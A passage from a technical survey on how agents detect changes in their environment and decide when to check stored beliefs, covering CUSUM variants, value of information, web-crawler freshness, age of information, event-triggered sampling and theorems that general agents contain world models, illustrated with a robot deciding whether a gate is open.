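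This method requires the probability of a change per step. DE-CuSum, which Banerjee and Veeravalli (2012), in *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection in Minimax Settings*, developed for agents without that knowledge, lets the CUSUM sum fall below zero. The agent then stops observing and adds a fixed amount μ to the sum at every step until it is back at zero. If μ is 0.33 bits in the corridor example, a clear day that takes the sum from zero to −0.58 lets the robot skip two days. The fraction of steps with an observation before the change is roughly

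μ / (μ + D(old||new))

which here is one half.

Banerjee and Veeravalli tested DE-CuSum on a signal whose average rises by three quarters of a standard deviation. The delay was only slightly longer with half the observations than with all of them, and about six steps longer with a quarter. The formula gives a delay of about 25 steps for ordinary CUSUM at one false alarm per 1,000 steps. The extra delay does not grow as false alarms become rarer, because after a change the sum soon climbs away from zero and the agent stops skipping observations. If the agent skipped half its observations at random, it would keep skipping them after the change, and the delay would roughly double. With DE-CuSum, a single observation that strongly suggests nothing has changed can lead the agent to skip many observations, even if a change comes right afterward. A limit on how far the sum can fall prevents this.

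Hou and colleagues combined this kind of skipping with their test for unknown changes, and the combined test could also omit half the observations without much extra delay.

An agent may also have a low-power sensor that it can leave on. Lubenia and Banerjee (2025), in *Quickest Change Detection with Cost-Constrained Experiment Design*, give the example of a battery-powered intruder alarm with a motion sensor and a video camera that is more accurate but uses more power. Under their rule, the alarm uses the camera while the sum is at or above zero and the motion sensor while it is below. The camera comes back on after a set number of motion readings, in case the motion sensor has missed an intruder. It comes back on sooner if the motion sensor picks up signs of an intruder, because these raise the sum.

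In Lubenia and Banerjee's simulations, a change shifted the better sensor's readings by one standard deviation and the weaker one's by three quarters. At one false alarm per 1,000 steps, the formula gives a delay of 14 steps for the better sensor alone and 18 for a random choice between the two at each step. With the better sensor in use half the time before the change, their rule detected the change faster than random choice did. They prove that the rule's delay is longer than the better sensor's alone by at most a constant, however rare false alarms are. They extend the rule to any number of sensors, as long as each can detect the change and the agent knows which are better.

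### World models that check their own predictions

A learned world model predicts what the agent will observe next, so the agent can use prediction errors to detect that the model is wrong. In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026), a robot predicts several steps ahead with DreamerV3, a method that trains an agent inside a learned world model. The robot reports an abnormal situation when the average error in the predicted observations or rewards passes a fixed threshold. Unlike CUSUM, this approach requires no description of the new law, but the robot cannot identify the cause from a large error alone.

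*Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* (2026) adds a second signal to prediction error. The system estimates the robot's current dynamics, such as the characteristics of its motors, and its world model uses this estimate to make predictions. The system compares both the estimate and the remaining prediction error with their normal ranges, so it can detect a change in the motors even if the world model adapts and keeps predicting well.

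The agent also has to decide what to do after an alarm. In *Changepoint-Aware World Models* (2026), the agent assumes that the world has changed, discards old training data and refits its model. In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, by Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, the agent assumes that a sensor has failed and discards the observation instead. It measures surprise by the KL divergence between the model's estimates of the current state with and without the new observation. An agent with several sensors ignores those that cause the most surprise. An agent with one sensor rejects an image if the model reconstructs it unusually badly, and acts on its own predictions until an acceptable image arrives.

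This protected simulated cars and robots against glare, noise and blocked cameras. For Cosmos, a model that generates video, it raised a quality score from 0.755 to 0.810 when the input was corrupted. But in the tests with several sensors, at least one always worked, and the sensors failed while the world's behaviour stayed the same. If the gate had a new motor, a robot that rejected surprising images could discard the evidence it needed. Piray and Daw describe the same confusion between change and noise in animals and people.

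*The Boiling Frog Threshold* (Hong, 2026) tests how well prediction error works for detecting gradual faults. Hong trained four simulated robots to walk or run and gave each a network that predicted its next observation. In every 1,000-step test, the velocity readings were correct for 300 steps and then drifted. In some tests the error in the readings grew by a fixed amount per step, and in others it swung back and forth every 100 steps. Hong tried 16 strengths of drift and three kinds of detector, based on the average prediction error, its variance and its most extreme values, and ran each combination for 80 episodes.

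Steadily growing drift was almost never detected below a certain strength and almost always detected above it. A more accurate model did not lower this threshold. The one-legged Hopper had the most accurate model but the highest threshold, between 0.007 and 0.012 per step. For the two-legged HalfCheetah, a larger network cut the average error from 0.254 to 0.145 but left the threshold almost unchanged. The main detector measures errors relative to their normal variation, which shrank as the errors did.

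None of the detectors detected the back-and-forth drift at any strength. Hong attributes this to positive and negative deviations canceling over each cycle. But the detectors use squared errors, which cannot cancel, so the cause remains uncertain. The comparison with steady drift is also uneven, because the same nominal strength produces drifts of different sizes. At 0.01, the steady drift adds up to 7 by the end of the test, while the back-and-forth drift never exceeds 0.01.

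In Hopper, a drift of 0.05 per step made the robot fall after an average of 25 steps, before any detector had raised the alarm, because the detectors needed about 50 steps of data. Hopper is unstable and fell in about half of the episodes with almost no drift, but the result shows that an alarm can come too late to be useful even when the fault is large. In Walker2d, a two-legged robot, the detectors raised false alarms in 12% to 44% of episodes with almost no drift.

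CUSUM did worst, raising false alarms in more than 95% of episodes without drift. Hong concludes that it is unsuitable for monitoring prediction errors, because it assumes steady noise and the size of a world model's errors varies as the robot moves. This rules out the simplest version of CUSUM. Veeravalli and Banerjee describe a version for observations that depend on earlier ones, but using it requires knowing how large the errors should normally be at each moment. Hong used simple networks and artificial faults, so the thresholds may differ for cameras and larger models.

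### Why an agent that never looks gets no alarm

Every method described here gets its evidence from observations. An agent that makes none has the same experience whether or not the world has changed, so D(new||old) is zero and the formula gives an infinite delay. In DE-CuSum, the sum cannot rise above zero without an observation. In the two-threshold rule, p rises as time passes, but at the same rate with or without a change. The agent can therefore use p to schedule checks without an alarm, but not to tell whether anything has changed.

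Rare observations can be almost as uninformative. If the robot looks at the gate every ten steps, each look provides 0.41 bits of evidence about the motor, nearly as much as when it looks at every step. It needs about 24 looks, or 240 steps. If it looks every 100 steps, the gate is about as likely to have changed state since the last look with the motor as without it. The robot would need about 49,000 looks, or nearly five million steps, to detect the motor, even though each look correctly shows whether the gate is open.

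An agent can also observe constantly without encountering the part of the world that has changed. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) tests whether agents can tell when a rule in a simulated environment has changed. It dates the change from the first observation that would have been impossible under the old rules, because the agent has nothing to detect until its actions trigger the new rule. Similarly, a program can't detect a change to a database entry that it never reads again.

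Some outdated beliefs therefore last longer than others. A robot that wrongly believes the gate is usually open will keep trying it and discover the mistake, but if it wrongly believes the gate is usually shut, it will take the detour every time and see nothing on the way that corrects the belief.

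## When a check is worth its cost

A robot that always takes the detour has to make a special trip to find out whether the gate is open. In 1966 Ronald Howard, one of the founders of decision analysis, proposed a way to calculate the value of such a trip in advance. The value of information is the expected result of deciding after an observation, minus the expected result of deciding without it. The trip is worth making if this value exceeds the cost of the trip.

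An observation is worth nothing if the agent would do the same thing whatever it saw. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) applies this rule to agents with long-term memory. In its example, an agent relies on the same memory to ship routine documents and a valuable item. A score that rates only the memory would be the same for both shipments, but a mistake would do far more damage with the valuable item, so the agent may need to check only before shipping that item.

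### How doubt about the gate grows

Let q be the chance that the gate's state now differs from what the robot last saw. After one more step it will differ if it already differed and the gate stays put (probability 0.98), or if it matched and the gate changes (probability 0.02):

qₖ₊₁ = 0.98qₖ + 0.02(1 − qₖ) = 0.02 + 0.96qₖ

The gap between q and one half therefore shrinks by 4% at every step. Since q is zero at the moment of looking, after k steps it is

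qₖ = (1 − 0.96ᵏ) / 2

The doubt is 2% after one step, 17% after ten and 44% after fifty. It grows by almost two percentage points a step at first, then levels off because the gate may have changed and then changed back.

If the two directions of change have different probabilities, the probability that a memory is wrong levels off above or below 50%, depending on which state was remembered. Suppose an open gate shuts with probability 0.01 per step and a shut one opens with probability 0.03. A memory of "open" is then never more than 25% likely to be wrong, but a memory of "shut" is more likely wrong than right after 27 steps.

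### The value of one check

Suppose the robot remembers the gate as open and is about to choose its route. If it drives to the gate and finds it shut, it loses L = 10 compared with taking the detour. If it takes the detour while the gate is open, it forgoes a gain of G = 4. Trying the gate therefore loses qL on average and the detour loses (1 − q)G. Without a check, the robot chooses the smaller loss. A check removes the loss altogether if its answer is right and stays right until the robot acts, so its value is

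min{qL, (1 − q)G}

Wu, Ding and Huang (2026), in *ERRAND*, use this formula to decide when a language-model agent should recheck its notes.

| Steps since the last look | Chance the gate is shut | Loss from trying the gate | Loss from the detour | Value of a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 3.92 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 0.11 | 1.09 | 3.57 | 1.09 |
| 17 | 0.25 | 2.50 | 3.00 | 2.50 |
| 21 | 0.29 | 2.88 | 2.85 | 2.85 |
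| 34 | 0.38 | 3.75 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 4.92 | 2.03 | 2.03 |

A check that costs 1 is worthwhile from step 6 onward, however long the robot waits, because the value of checking never falls back below 2. A check that costs 2.5 is worthwhile only between about steps 17 and 34. Before that, the robot should rely on its memory and try the gate. After that, it should take the detour without checking, because the chance that the gate is open is too small to justify the check.

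The value of a check peaks where the two losses are equal, at q = G/(L + G), or 0.29. The peak value is LG/(L + G), or 2.86, so a check that costs more than this is never worth making. If the cargo is valuable enough that L is 100, a check costing 1 is worth making after a single step. If L is only 1, the peak value is 0.8, so the same check is never worth making.

If a change can't be reversed, the value of checking for it eventually falls to zero. If builders might permanently brick up the gate, with probability 0.02 per step, the chance that they have done so after k steps is 1 − 0.98ᵏ, which approaches 1. A check costing 1 is then worth making from step 6 to step 68. After that, the robot can assume the gate is bricked up.

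The figures above assume a check that is never wrong. With the camera that is right nine times in ten, a report of "shut" one step after the robot saw the gate open raises the chance that it is shut to only 0.16. This is below the 0.29 threshold for taking the detour, so the robot would try the gate anyway, and the report is worth nothing even though it carries about 0.05 bits. From step 3, a report of "shut" is enough to send the robot on the detour, so the camera starts to have value. Its value peaks at about 2.3 at step 21, so it never justifies a cost of 2.5. After that its value declines, although the information it provides keeps increasing for as long as doubt grows.

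### Refresh schedules

One check can inform several decisions. Suppose the robot chooses a route for another robot at every step and never learns the outcome of the trip. A perfect check that costs 1 is then worth making much earlier than step 6. The best schedule is to check again three steps after seeing the gate open and five steps after seeing it shut. The second interval is longer because wrongly believing the gate is shut loses only 4 per trip. Including the checks, the average loss is 0.44 per step, compared with 2 if the other robot always takes the detour.

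A simple rule comes close to the first of these intervals. While doubt is small, it grows by about p per step, where p is the probability of change. If the robot checks every n steps at a cost of c, the checks cost c/n per step and the errors about Lpn/2. The sum is lowest at

n = √(2c / (Lp))

which for the gate is 3.2 steps. A check that costs four times as much should be half as frequent, and a gate that changes four times as often deserves only twice as many checks. Ferguson and Kleinrock (2023), in *Optimal Update Times for Stale Information Metrics Including the Age of Information*, study the same trade-off in a general model that allows information to lose its value over time in different ways.

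The problem is harder when many stored facts compete for a limited number of checks. Search engines keep copies of millions of web pages and have to choose which ones to revisit. Cho and Garcia-Molina, in *Synchronizing a database to Improve Freshness*, assume that each page changes at random moments, λ times a day on average, and that a crawler visits it f times a day at equal intervals. The chance that a copy is still right a time t after a visit is e^(−λt). Averaging this between visits gives the page's freshness, the fraction of time for which the copy is right:

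freshness = (1 − e^(−r)) / r, where r = λ/f

If the crawler makes evenly spaced visits to a page as often as the page changes, the copy is right 63% of the time. The same number of visits at random times would give 50%. To reach 80% with even spacing, the crawler has to visit more than twice as often as the page changes. *Optimal robot scheduling for Web search engines* also concludes that visits to a page should be as evenly spaced as possible.

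Cho and Garcia-Molina prove that visiting every page equally often always gives at least as much freshness as visiting in proportion to the rate of change, though the proportional policy seems more natural. In their example, a crawler can make one visit a day, and there are two pages. One changes once a day, at an unknown moment, and the other changes once in each ninth of a day, also at an unknown moment. If the crawler visits the slow page at midday, there is an even chance that the day's change has already happened and the copy will stay right for another half day, so the expected gain is a quarter of a day. A visit to the fast page in the middle of one of its periods has the same even chance of coming after the change, but the copy then stays right for only an eighteenth of a day, so the expected gain is a thirty-sixth of a day.

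They also calculate the best schedule for five visits a day to five pages:

| Changes per day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits per day for the most freshness | 1.15 | 1.36 | 1.35 | 1.14 | 0 |
| Visits per day for the lowest age | 0.84 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.07 | 1.09 |

To maximize freshness, the crawler should not visit the page that changes fastest. A visit to that page produces a copy that stays correct for a fifth of a day on average. Under the best schedule, an extra visit to any of the other four pages adds slightly more correct time, about 0.22 days. By the freshness formula, this schedule keeps the copies correct 37.4% of the time, compared with 36.5% for equal visits and 31.7% for proportional ones. Most of the improvement over proportional visits therefore comes from not visiting fast-changing pages more often, rather than from fine-tuning the schedule.

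The second row of the table reflects a different aim, which is to keep age low. Age is the time since the page first differed from the copy, and it is zero while the copy is right. The age of a page that the crawler never visits grows without limit, so the fastest-changing page now gets the most visits, although only slightly more than the others. The advice to abandon fast-changing facts thus applies where a wrong copy does the same harm however long it has been wrong. The advice also depends on all pages being equally important, and users may care most about the ones that change fastest.

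To test their model of change, Cho and Garcia-Molina crawled about 720,000 pages on 270 popular sites every day for four months in 1999. Among pages that changed every ten days on average, the intervals between changes closely followed the exponential pattern the model predicts. But daily visits can detect at most one change a day, so the data are of little use for testing the model on pages that change very fast, which get few or no visits under the best schedule.

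### Age of information

A sensor that reports over a network needs a rule for how often to send updates. *Age of Information* (Yates, Sun and colleagues, 2020) surveys research that measures how current a receiver's knowledge is by the time since the sensor generated the newest update received. Unlike Cho and Garcia-Molina's age, this age counts from the moment of observation, even if nothing has changed since. It rises by one second per second and drops when a newer update arrives.

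Sending more often lowers the age only up to a point. Suppose a sensor generates ρ updates per second at random moments, and they wait in line for a link that takes a random time, one second on average, to transmit each. The average age in seconds is

1 + 1/ρ + ρ²/(1 − ρ)

With one update every ten seconds, the newest update received is 11.0 seconds old on average, mostly because updates are rare. With nine updates every ten seconds, the average age is 10.2 seconds, mostly because updates go out of date while they wait in line. The minimum is 3.5 seconds, when the link is busy 53% of the time (ρ = 0.53). Delivering as many messages as possible would mean keeping the link almost always busy, while minimizing each message's delay would mean keeping it almost empty.

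If each new update interrupts the one in transmission, no queue forms. In the example above, the average age then falls to 1 + 1/ρ, and sending updates faster always lowers it. But this depends on the transmission times being random. If every transmission takes exactly one second, the average age is e^ρ/ρ, which rises from 2.7 seconds at one update per second to 6.7 seconds at three, because most updates are interrupted before they get through.

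A sensor that can tell when the link is free doesn't need to queue its updates. Sun, Uysal-Biyikoglu and colleagues (2016) show in *Update or Wait* that pausing before sending the next update can give a lower average age than sending it as soon as the last one arrives, a policy engineers call zero-wait. In their example, transmission times follow the repeating pattern 0, 0, 2, 2 seconds. Under zero-wait, the sensor sends both instant updates at the same moment, so the second contains nothing new and wastes a fast transmission. If the sensor waits half a second after each instant update, the average age falls from 2 seconds to 1.85. By their formula, the best wait is 0.83 seconds, which gives an average age of 1.83 seconds.

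The saving is small here, but Sun and colleagues find that zero-wait can be far from optimal when transmission times vary widely, when one slow transmission tends to follow another, or when the harm from old information rises steeply with its age. Zero-wait is optimal if every transmission takes the same time and harm is proportional to age.

On real networks, the opposite advice can apply. When Barakat, Keates and colleagues ran experiments with a server on the internet, zero-wait did about twice as badly as continuous sending in both the age of the information and the number of updates delivered. In Sun and colleagues' model, the channel carries one update at a time and the sensor receives confirmation as soon as it arrives. An internet connection can carry several updates at once, so a sensor that waits for each confirmation leaves much of that capacity unused.

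How much an observation's age matters depends on what the sensor measures. Yates and colleagues prove that, for a process like the gate, an older observation never carries more information about the present than a newer one, as long as the timing of observations doesn't depend on the state. The error from old information grows exponentially with age in an unstable system and levels off in a stable one.

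The best time to wait before checking again can depend on the state the last check reported as well as the age of that report. *Utilizing the Perceived Age to Maximize Freshness in Query-Based Update Systems* (2026) shows this for a monitor that queries a system switching between two states. When both states are long-lasting, a rule that uses only the age does about as well as the best rule.

### Sending an observation only when something happens

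Suppose a guard at the gate sends the robot a message whenever the gate changes, and the messages arrive immediately. The guard sends one message every fifty steps on average, and the robot is always right. If the guard instead reports every fifty steps, whether or not the gate has changed, the number of messages is the same, but the robot's memory is wrong 28% of the time. When the guard reports every change, the latest message is reliable however old it is, because the guard would have sent another if the gate had changed since.

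Control engineers call this event-triggered or event-based sampling. Åström and Bernhardsson (1999), in *Comparison of Periodic and Event Based Sampling for First-Order Stochastic Systems*, compare it with periodic sampling for a quantity x that drifts at random and that a controller tries to keep near zero. The variance of the drift grows by 1 per unit of time. A periodic controller measures x at intervals of h and then applies a steady correction until the next measurement. The best such controller keeps the average squared deviation at

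(3 + √3)h/6 ≈ 0.79h

The event-based controller does nothing until x reaches a distance d from zero in either direction, then resets it to zero with a single sharp push. The random drift takes an average time of d² to reach this limit, so setting d² = h gives both controllers the same average number of corrections. The event-based controller's average squared deviation is then d²/6, or 0.17h. The periodic controller's is 4.7 times as large, so it would have to sample 4.7 times as often to do equally well.

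Part of this advantage comes from the sharp push. If the periodic controller can also reset x to zero at each measurement, its average squared deviation falls to h/2, and the ratio falls from 4.7 to 3. Most of the rest comes from timing. A periodic controller sometimes acts when x is already near zero, and sometimes lets x wander far from zero before the next measurement. Åström and Bernhardsson find a larger advantage for unstable systems, especially when samples are infrequent. *Comparison of Riemann and Lebesque sampling for first order stochastic systems* (Åström and Bernhardsson, 2002) again limits the claim to some simple systems.

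The comparison includes corrections but not measurements, and a controller can act at the moment x reaches the limit only if something watches x all the time. Åström and Bernhardsson also consider a sensor that measures at short intervals and a controller that acts only if x is beyond the limit. With measurements every tenth of d², their formula gives an average squared deviation about 45% higher than with continuous watching, which is still less than half that of periodic resets. Event-triggered sampling therefore saves bandwidth and control effort where a guard or a low-power sensor can stay at the scene, but not for a robot that has to look for itself. A robot that relies on a guard also needs to know that the guard is awake, since otherwise it can't take the lack of a message to mean that x is within the limit.

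### Choosing between observing and betting

In most everyday choices, acting also brings information, so it is hard to tell how much people would give up just to look. Tversky and Edwards separated acting from observing in 1966 with a task that psychologists call "observe or bet". In each trial, one of two lights comes on. The participant can bet on one of them and learn the result only at the end of the game, or give up the bet, and any earnings from it, to see which light comes on.

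If one light is always more likely, all the observations should come first, because an early observation can improve every later bet. The participant should watch until sure enough which light is more likely, then bet on it for the rest of the game. People rarely do this and instead keep going back to check, even though the odds never change.

*Information versus reward in a changing world* (Navarro and Newell, 2014) extends the analysis to lights whose bias can change. Its model learner assumes some probability of change per trial and bets only when its confidence is above a threshold, for example 75%. Since a bet reveals nothing, confidence declines during a run of bets, just as the robot's belief about the gate does. When confidence falls below the threshold, the learner observes again. This policy is simpler than the optimal one, which would also account for how many bets remain and would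 never observe on the last trial, because no later bet could benefit.

Navarro and Newell ran the learner on one pair of 50-trial games, with a point for each correct bet and a point off for each wrong one:

| Learner's assumption | Stable world | Changing world |
|---|---|---|
| The bias never changes | 29 points | −11 points |
| The bias changes on 5% of trials | 21 points | 15 points |

The learner that assumed change lost 8 points in the stable game by making unnecessary observations. The learner that assumed stability ended 26 points behind in the changing game because it kept betting on the wrong light. These results come from single runs, and the size of the 26-point gap depends on how early the change comes.

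In the experiment, 108 people recruited online each played five games of 50 trials. One light came on 70% of the time and the other 30%, but participants did not know these figures. The bias stayed the same for one group and reversed once in four of the five games for the other, who knew that rare changes were possible. The stable group observed more than the changing group in the first ten trials and less in the rest, as the model predicts.

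Some games used identical sequences of lights in both conditions, so the effect of experience could be separated from that of the instructions. When such a game came first, the two groups behaved alike, so the warning about changes had no visible effect by itself. When it came third or fifth, the groups behaved differently because they had learned from the earlier games how stable the world was.

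Navarro and Newell then looked for the assumptions that made their model behave most like each participant. People in the changing condition acted as if the bias changed on 7.5% of trials, when the true rate was 1.6%. People in the stable condition acted as if it changed on 3.5% of trials, when it never did. The stable group also wanted to be more certain before betting, about 71% compared with 63% for the changing group, perhaps because in a changing world it makes sense to bet before an opportunity disappears.

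These rates are estimates from a flexible model, which has ten parameters fitted to each participant's 25 blocks of trials. In the model, participants make late observations only because they expect change, but some may simply have been curious. The finding that people look more often than the true rate of change justifies is therefore more reliable than the figures of 7.5% and 3.5%.

Navarro and Newell argue that the excess may be sensible, since people cannot know the true rate and underestimating it can do much more harm than overestimating it. The square-root rule for the gate supports this only for extreme errors. A robot that assumes four times the true rate checks twice as often as it should, and one that assumes a quarter of the true rate checks half as often as it should. Either mistake raises the combined loss from checks and errors by 25%. A robot that assumes a rate of zero never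 checks again, so it keeps trying the gate long after its memory has become useless and loses 5 per trip on average. A robot that checks before every trip loses only 1, though it would do worse than the robot that never checks if a check cost more than 5.

Looking more than necessary can also make results steadier. *Information-Seeking Decision Strategies Mitigate Risk in Dynamic, Uncertain Environments* (Barendregt, Gold and colleagues, 2025) simulates animals choosing between two food patches. At each point, an animal could take another noisy observation or commit to a patch, after which the better patch might change. One strategy maximized expected food, and the other minimized uncertainty about which patch was better. The first collected slightly more food on average, but the second collected it more reliably. The second strategy sometimes gathers information that will not improve its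 choices, which is wasteful by Howard's rule. The waste is small in this task because all the information concerns which patch to choose. An animal that would starve after a few bad days could be better off with the steadier supply.

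## How much of the world an agent should store

The rules for timing a check apply only if the agent has stored something worth checking. In *Intelligence without representation* (1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that an agent can do without an explicit model of its world. Later theorems show that any agent able to pursue many different goals contains a model of its environment, even if nobody designed one into it. Another approach gives the agent a compressed model and penalizes the agent for every bit of information it takes from its sensors.

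### The world as its own best model

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) summarises Brooks's view that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can emerge from a loop of perception and action. The argument for this view is that accurate models of real environments are hard to learn, and a model's errors limit how well an agent can plan with it. The world itself is never out of date, so on this view an agent that reacts quickly to what it observes has little reason to store anything.

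A fielder who runs so that the angle of gaze to the ball stays constant will reach the landing point without predicting the ball's path. *Learning Task-Driven Control Policies via Information Bottlenecks* (2020) uses this rule to illustrate that robust policies often depend on very little information about the state. Policies that depend on everything the sensors deliver are often fragile, because noise in irrelevant details affects what the agent does. An agent that senses frequently can therefore still act poorly if it responds to the wrong parts of each observation.

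Brooks's argument is weakest for things the agent cannot see when it has to act. Suppose the robot chooses its route at a junction where it cannot see the gate. As before, it loses 10 if it finds the gate shut and 4 if it takes the detour while the gate is open. Without memory, its best policy is always to take the detour, which loses 2 per trip on average. If it acts on its memory of what it saw ten steps ago, the average loss falls to 1.17.

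Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, gives a starker example, in which an agent must take different actions in two identical-looking places to reach its goal. An agent with no memory and fixed responses takes the same action in both places and never reaches the goal. If it acts at random, it gets there eventually, taking four steps on average if a wrong action leaves it where it is. With one bit of memory, it needs only two steps.

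### The model inside a capable agent

The term "world model" is ambiguous. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists uses that range from video generators to learned simulators, and adds that a world model need not capture every aspect of the environment. Richens and colleagues define a world model narrowly, as any approximation, within a stated error, of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

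Their theorem applies to environments with finitely many states, all reachable from one another, and a law of change that stays the same. The agent sees the full state at every step and never acts at random. Its goals are sequences of up to n sub-goals, such as reaching the gate and then pressing a button, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal of this kind, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Anyone who can find out what the agent would do for each goal can then calculate every transition probability P with an error of at most

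√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The proof makes the agent commit to one of two goals with its first action. Under one goal, the gate must change at most k times in the next 100 steps the agent observes, and under the other it must change more than k times. The agent cannot influence the gate, so it does best to choose the more likely outcome. If the gate changes with probability 0.02, the better choice is "more than k" when k is 1 and "at most k" when k is 2. The value of k at which the agent switches shows that it expects about two changes in 100 steps.

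The guarantee is weak for rare events. If an agent achieves 90% of the best possible success rate on goals with up to 100 sub-goals, the error in its modeled probability that the gate changes can be as large as 0.021. The true probability is 0.02, so the agent's model may be one in which the gate never changes. Guaranteeing an error of at most a tenth of the true value requires goals with about 11,000 sub-goals. An agent whose goals all concern the very next state needs no model, and even if it is optimal, its choices do not narrow down any single transition probability.

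Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals of every depth, which violated the theorem's condition. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly as 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

Cifuentes removes two of the assumptions. The first is that the agent never acts at random. If it sometimes does, the theorem still holds for δ below one half, but with a looser error limit. This proof cannot work with a larger δ, because an agent that chose between the two bets by tossing a coin would achieve at least half of the best possible success rate while revealing nothing. Cifuentes also shows that, for agents that do not randomise, choices between just two sequences are enough, so the number of goals the proof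 needs grows only in proportion to n.

The second assumption is that the agent sees the full state. The theorem still holds without this assumption, but the reason makes the result less impressive. The goals refer to true states and have no deadline, so after its first choice the agent can succeed as often as possible by moving at random. It may achieve a goal without knowing that it has. If the goals referred to observations instead, and all states looked the same, the best policy would not depend on the transition probabilities, and nobody could recover those probabilities from the policy.

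An earlier theorem covers changes in the world instead of changes of goal. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that makes a single decision, which does not affect the variables its reward depends on. Someone may intervene on any of those variables, for example by fixing its value or shifting it by a constant. If the agent chooses optimally after every such intervention and every random mixture of them, then in almost all environments one can recover the complete causal model from its choices: which variables affect its reward, which of them cause which, and with what probabilities. If its choices are slightly worse than optimal, the recovered model has errors in proportion to the shortfall and may lack some weak causal links.

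The gate also illustrates this proof. Suppose somebody locks the gate with probability m, and the robot knows m. With the losses of 10 and 4, the robot should try the gate only if the chance that it is open is above 0.71. If the robot switches to the detour when m reaches 0.2, an observer can conclude that, if the gate is unlocked, the robot thinks the chance that it is open is 0.71/0.8, or 0.89.

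An agent needs more knowledge to cope with interventions than to cope with new goals. Suppose a lamp by the gate changes whenever the gate does. The robot can plan for any goal knowing only that the two change together, but to predict what happens after somebody unscrews the lamp, it has to know which one controls the other.

Both papers compare their results with the good regulator theorem of Conant and Ashby (1970). That theorem counts any fixed rule from states to actions as a model, so it shows much less than people often think, which is that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it. A robot that always presses the button that shuts the gate would count as having a model, although it does the same thing whatever the state of the gate. The newer theorems avoid this problem by requiring success at many goals or under many interventions.

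These results show that a flexible agent needs knowledge of how its world works. They do not prove that the agent uses this knowledge to plan, or that it must remember the current state of anything. The agent in the 2025 theorem sees the whole state at every step, so it could satisfy the theorem without storing the gate's current state.

The theorems also don't show that the model stays current. In the 2025 theorem and its extension, the law of change is fixed. If somebody fits the motor, an agent that still expects two changes in 100 steps will bet on "at most 5", which now comes true about once in 50,000 attempts. The agent then no longer meets the theorem's condition, so the theorem no longer applies to it. In the 2024 theorem the world does change, but the agent knows which change has occurred. Richens and Everitt point out that coping with unknown changes is harder and so requires at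 least as much knowledge. The agent must also make observations to find out what has changed. Richens and colleagues likewise conclude that an agent that cannot learn an adequate model in advance will have to keep learning as it acts, no faster than it can interact with the world.

### A price on every bit

Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *Robust Predictable Control*, let the agent keep a model but limit what it takes from its sensors. An encoder φ turns each state s into a summary z, and the policy sees only the summary. A model m predicts the next summary from the present one and the action. Training maximises the expected discounted reward, subject to a limit on information over the whole task:

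I(s₁, s₂, …; z₁, z₂, …) ≤ C

In practice the agent pays a price λ per bit, which training adjusts to meet the limit. Its reward at each step becomes

r − λ [log φ(zₜ₊₁ | sₜ₊₁) − log m(zₜ₊₁ | zₜ, aₜ)]

The first logarithm measures the detail in the new summary, and the second subtracts whatever the model had already predicted. If the robot copies the gate's state into its summary at every step, a method without this subtraction counts one bit per step. With the subtraction and a correct model, the count is only the gate's entropy rate, an average of 0.14 bits per step.

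The agent can reduce the information it needs from observations by predicting better or by behaving more predictably. In a driving simulation, policies with a tight limit on this information overtook fewer cars and kept a longer distance from the car in front, because driving close to other cars requires precise information about their positions. In a simulated walking task with a limit of 0.3 bits per observation, the method achieved a return of 3,562, compared with 1,978 for a recurrent network under the same limit and about 530 for methods that compress each observation separately.

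Ignoring most of each observation helps when sensing fails, because corruption in part of an observation is then unlikely to affect the policy. When an observation is missing, the agent uses its own prediction instead, which is usually close because the agent has learned to stay where its predictions are good. Eysenbach and colleagues dropped observations at random in two simulated robots. As the share of missing observations grew, their method kept more of its reward than the alternatives did.

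They also prove that a policy that runs entirely on its own predictions earns at most R√(C/2) less than one that observes, where R is the highest possible return and C is in nats. The bound is informative only if C is below 2 nats for the whole task. With a discount factor of 0.99, even 0.3 bits per observation adds up to about 21 nats, which makes the bound more than three times R, so the experiments are better evidence than the theorem.

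The method can fail when the world changes after training, because the robot learns which information is worth the penalty per bit from training conditions. Suppose a corridor is blocked at random on 2% of days. Driving into a blockage loses 10, and a needless detour loses 4. With a penalty of 2 per bit, registering the corridor's state every day loses 0.28 per day on average, while always taking the corridor loses 0.2. The robot therefore learns to ignore the corridor's state. If blockages later rise to 20% of days, ignoring it loses 2 per day, although registering it would lose only 1.44. The camera still shows every blockage, but the encoder discards that information, so the robot has no evidence that its model is out of date.

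A change in the dynamics also makes the substitute predictions worse. With the motor fitted, a robot that copies the gate's state but still predicts with the old probability of 0.02 uses 1.15 bits per step instead of 0.14. Its predictions are now much less accurate, so it loses more whenever an observation is missing.

Not every change has this effect. When Eysenbach and colleagues made a four-legged robot's body heavier or the ground more slippery after training, the compressed policies did better than an uncompressed one. A cautious gait probably leaves a margin for such changes, whereas a robot that has learned to ignore blockages has no margin for them. Policies that use few bits often earn less reward on the tasks they were trained for. Planning for the worst world in a KL ball has a similar drawback, and it also requires the designer to specify how much the world might change, which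 a limit on bits does not.

### Dividing information between memory and sensors

A limit on sensing alone favours agents with large memories. In Fox and Tishby's model of 2012, memory has a limit too, R_M bits per step alongside R_S for the senses. If Mₜ is the agent's memory after the observation Oₜ, its average information rates have to satisfy

I(Mₜ₋₁, Oₜ; Mₜ) ≤ R_M + R_S

I(Mₜ₋₁; Mₜ | Oₜ) ≤ R_M

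I(Oₜ; Mₜ | Mₜ₋₁) ≤ R_S

The first line limits the total. The second covers information that only the old memory can supply, and the third covers what only the new observation can supply.

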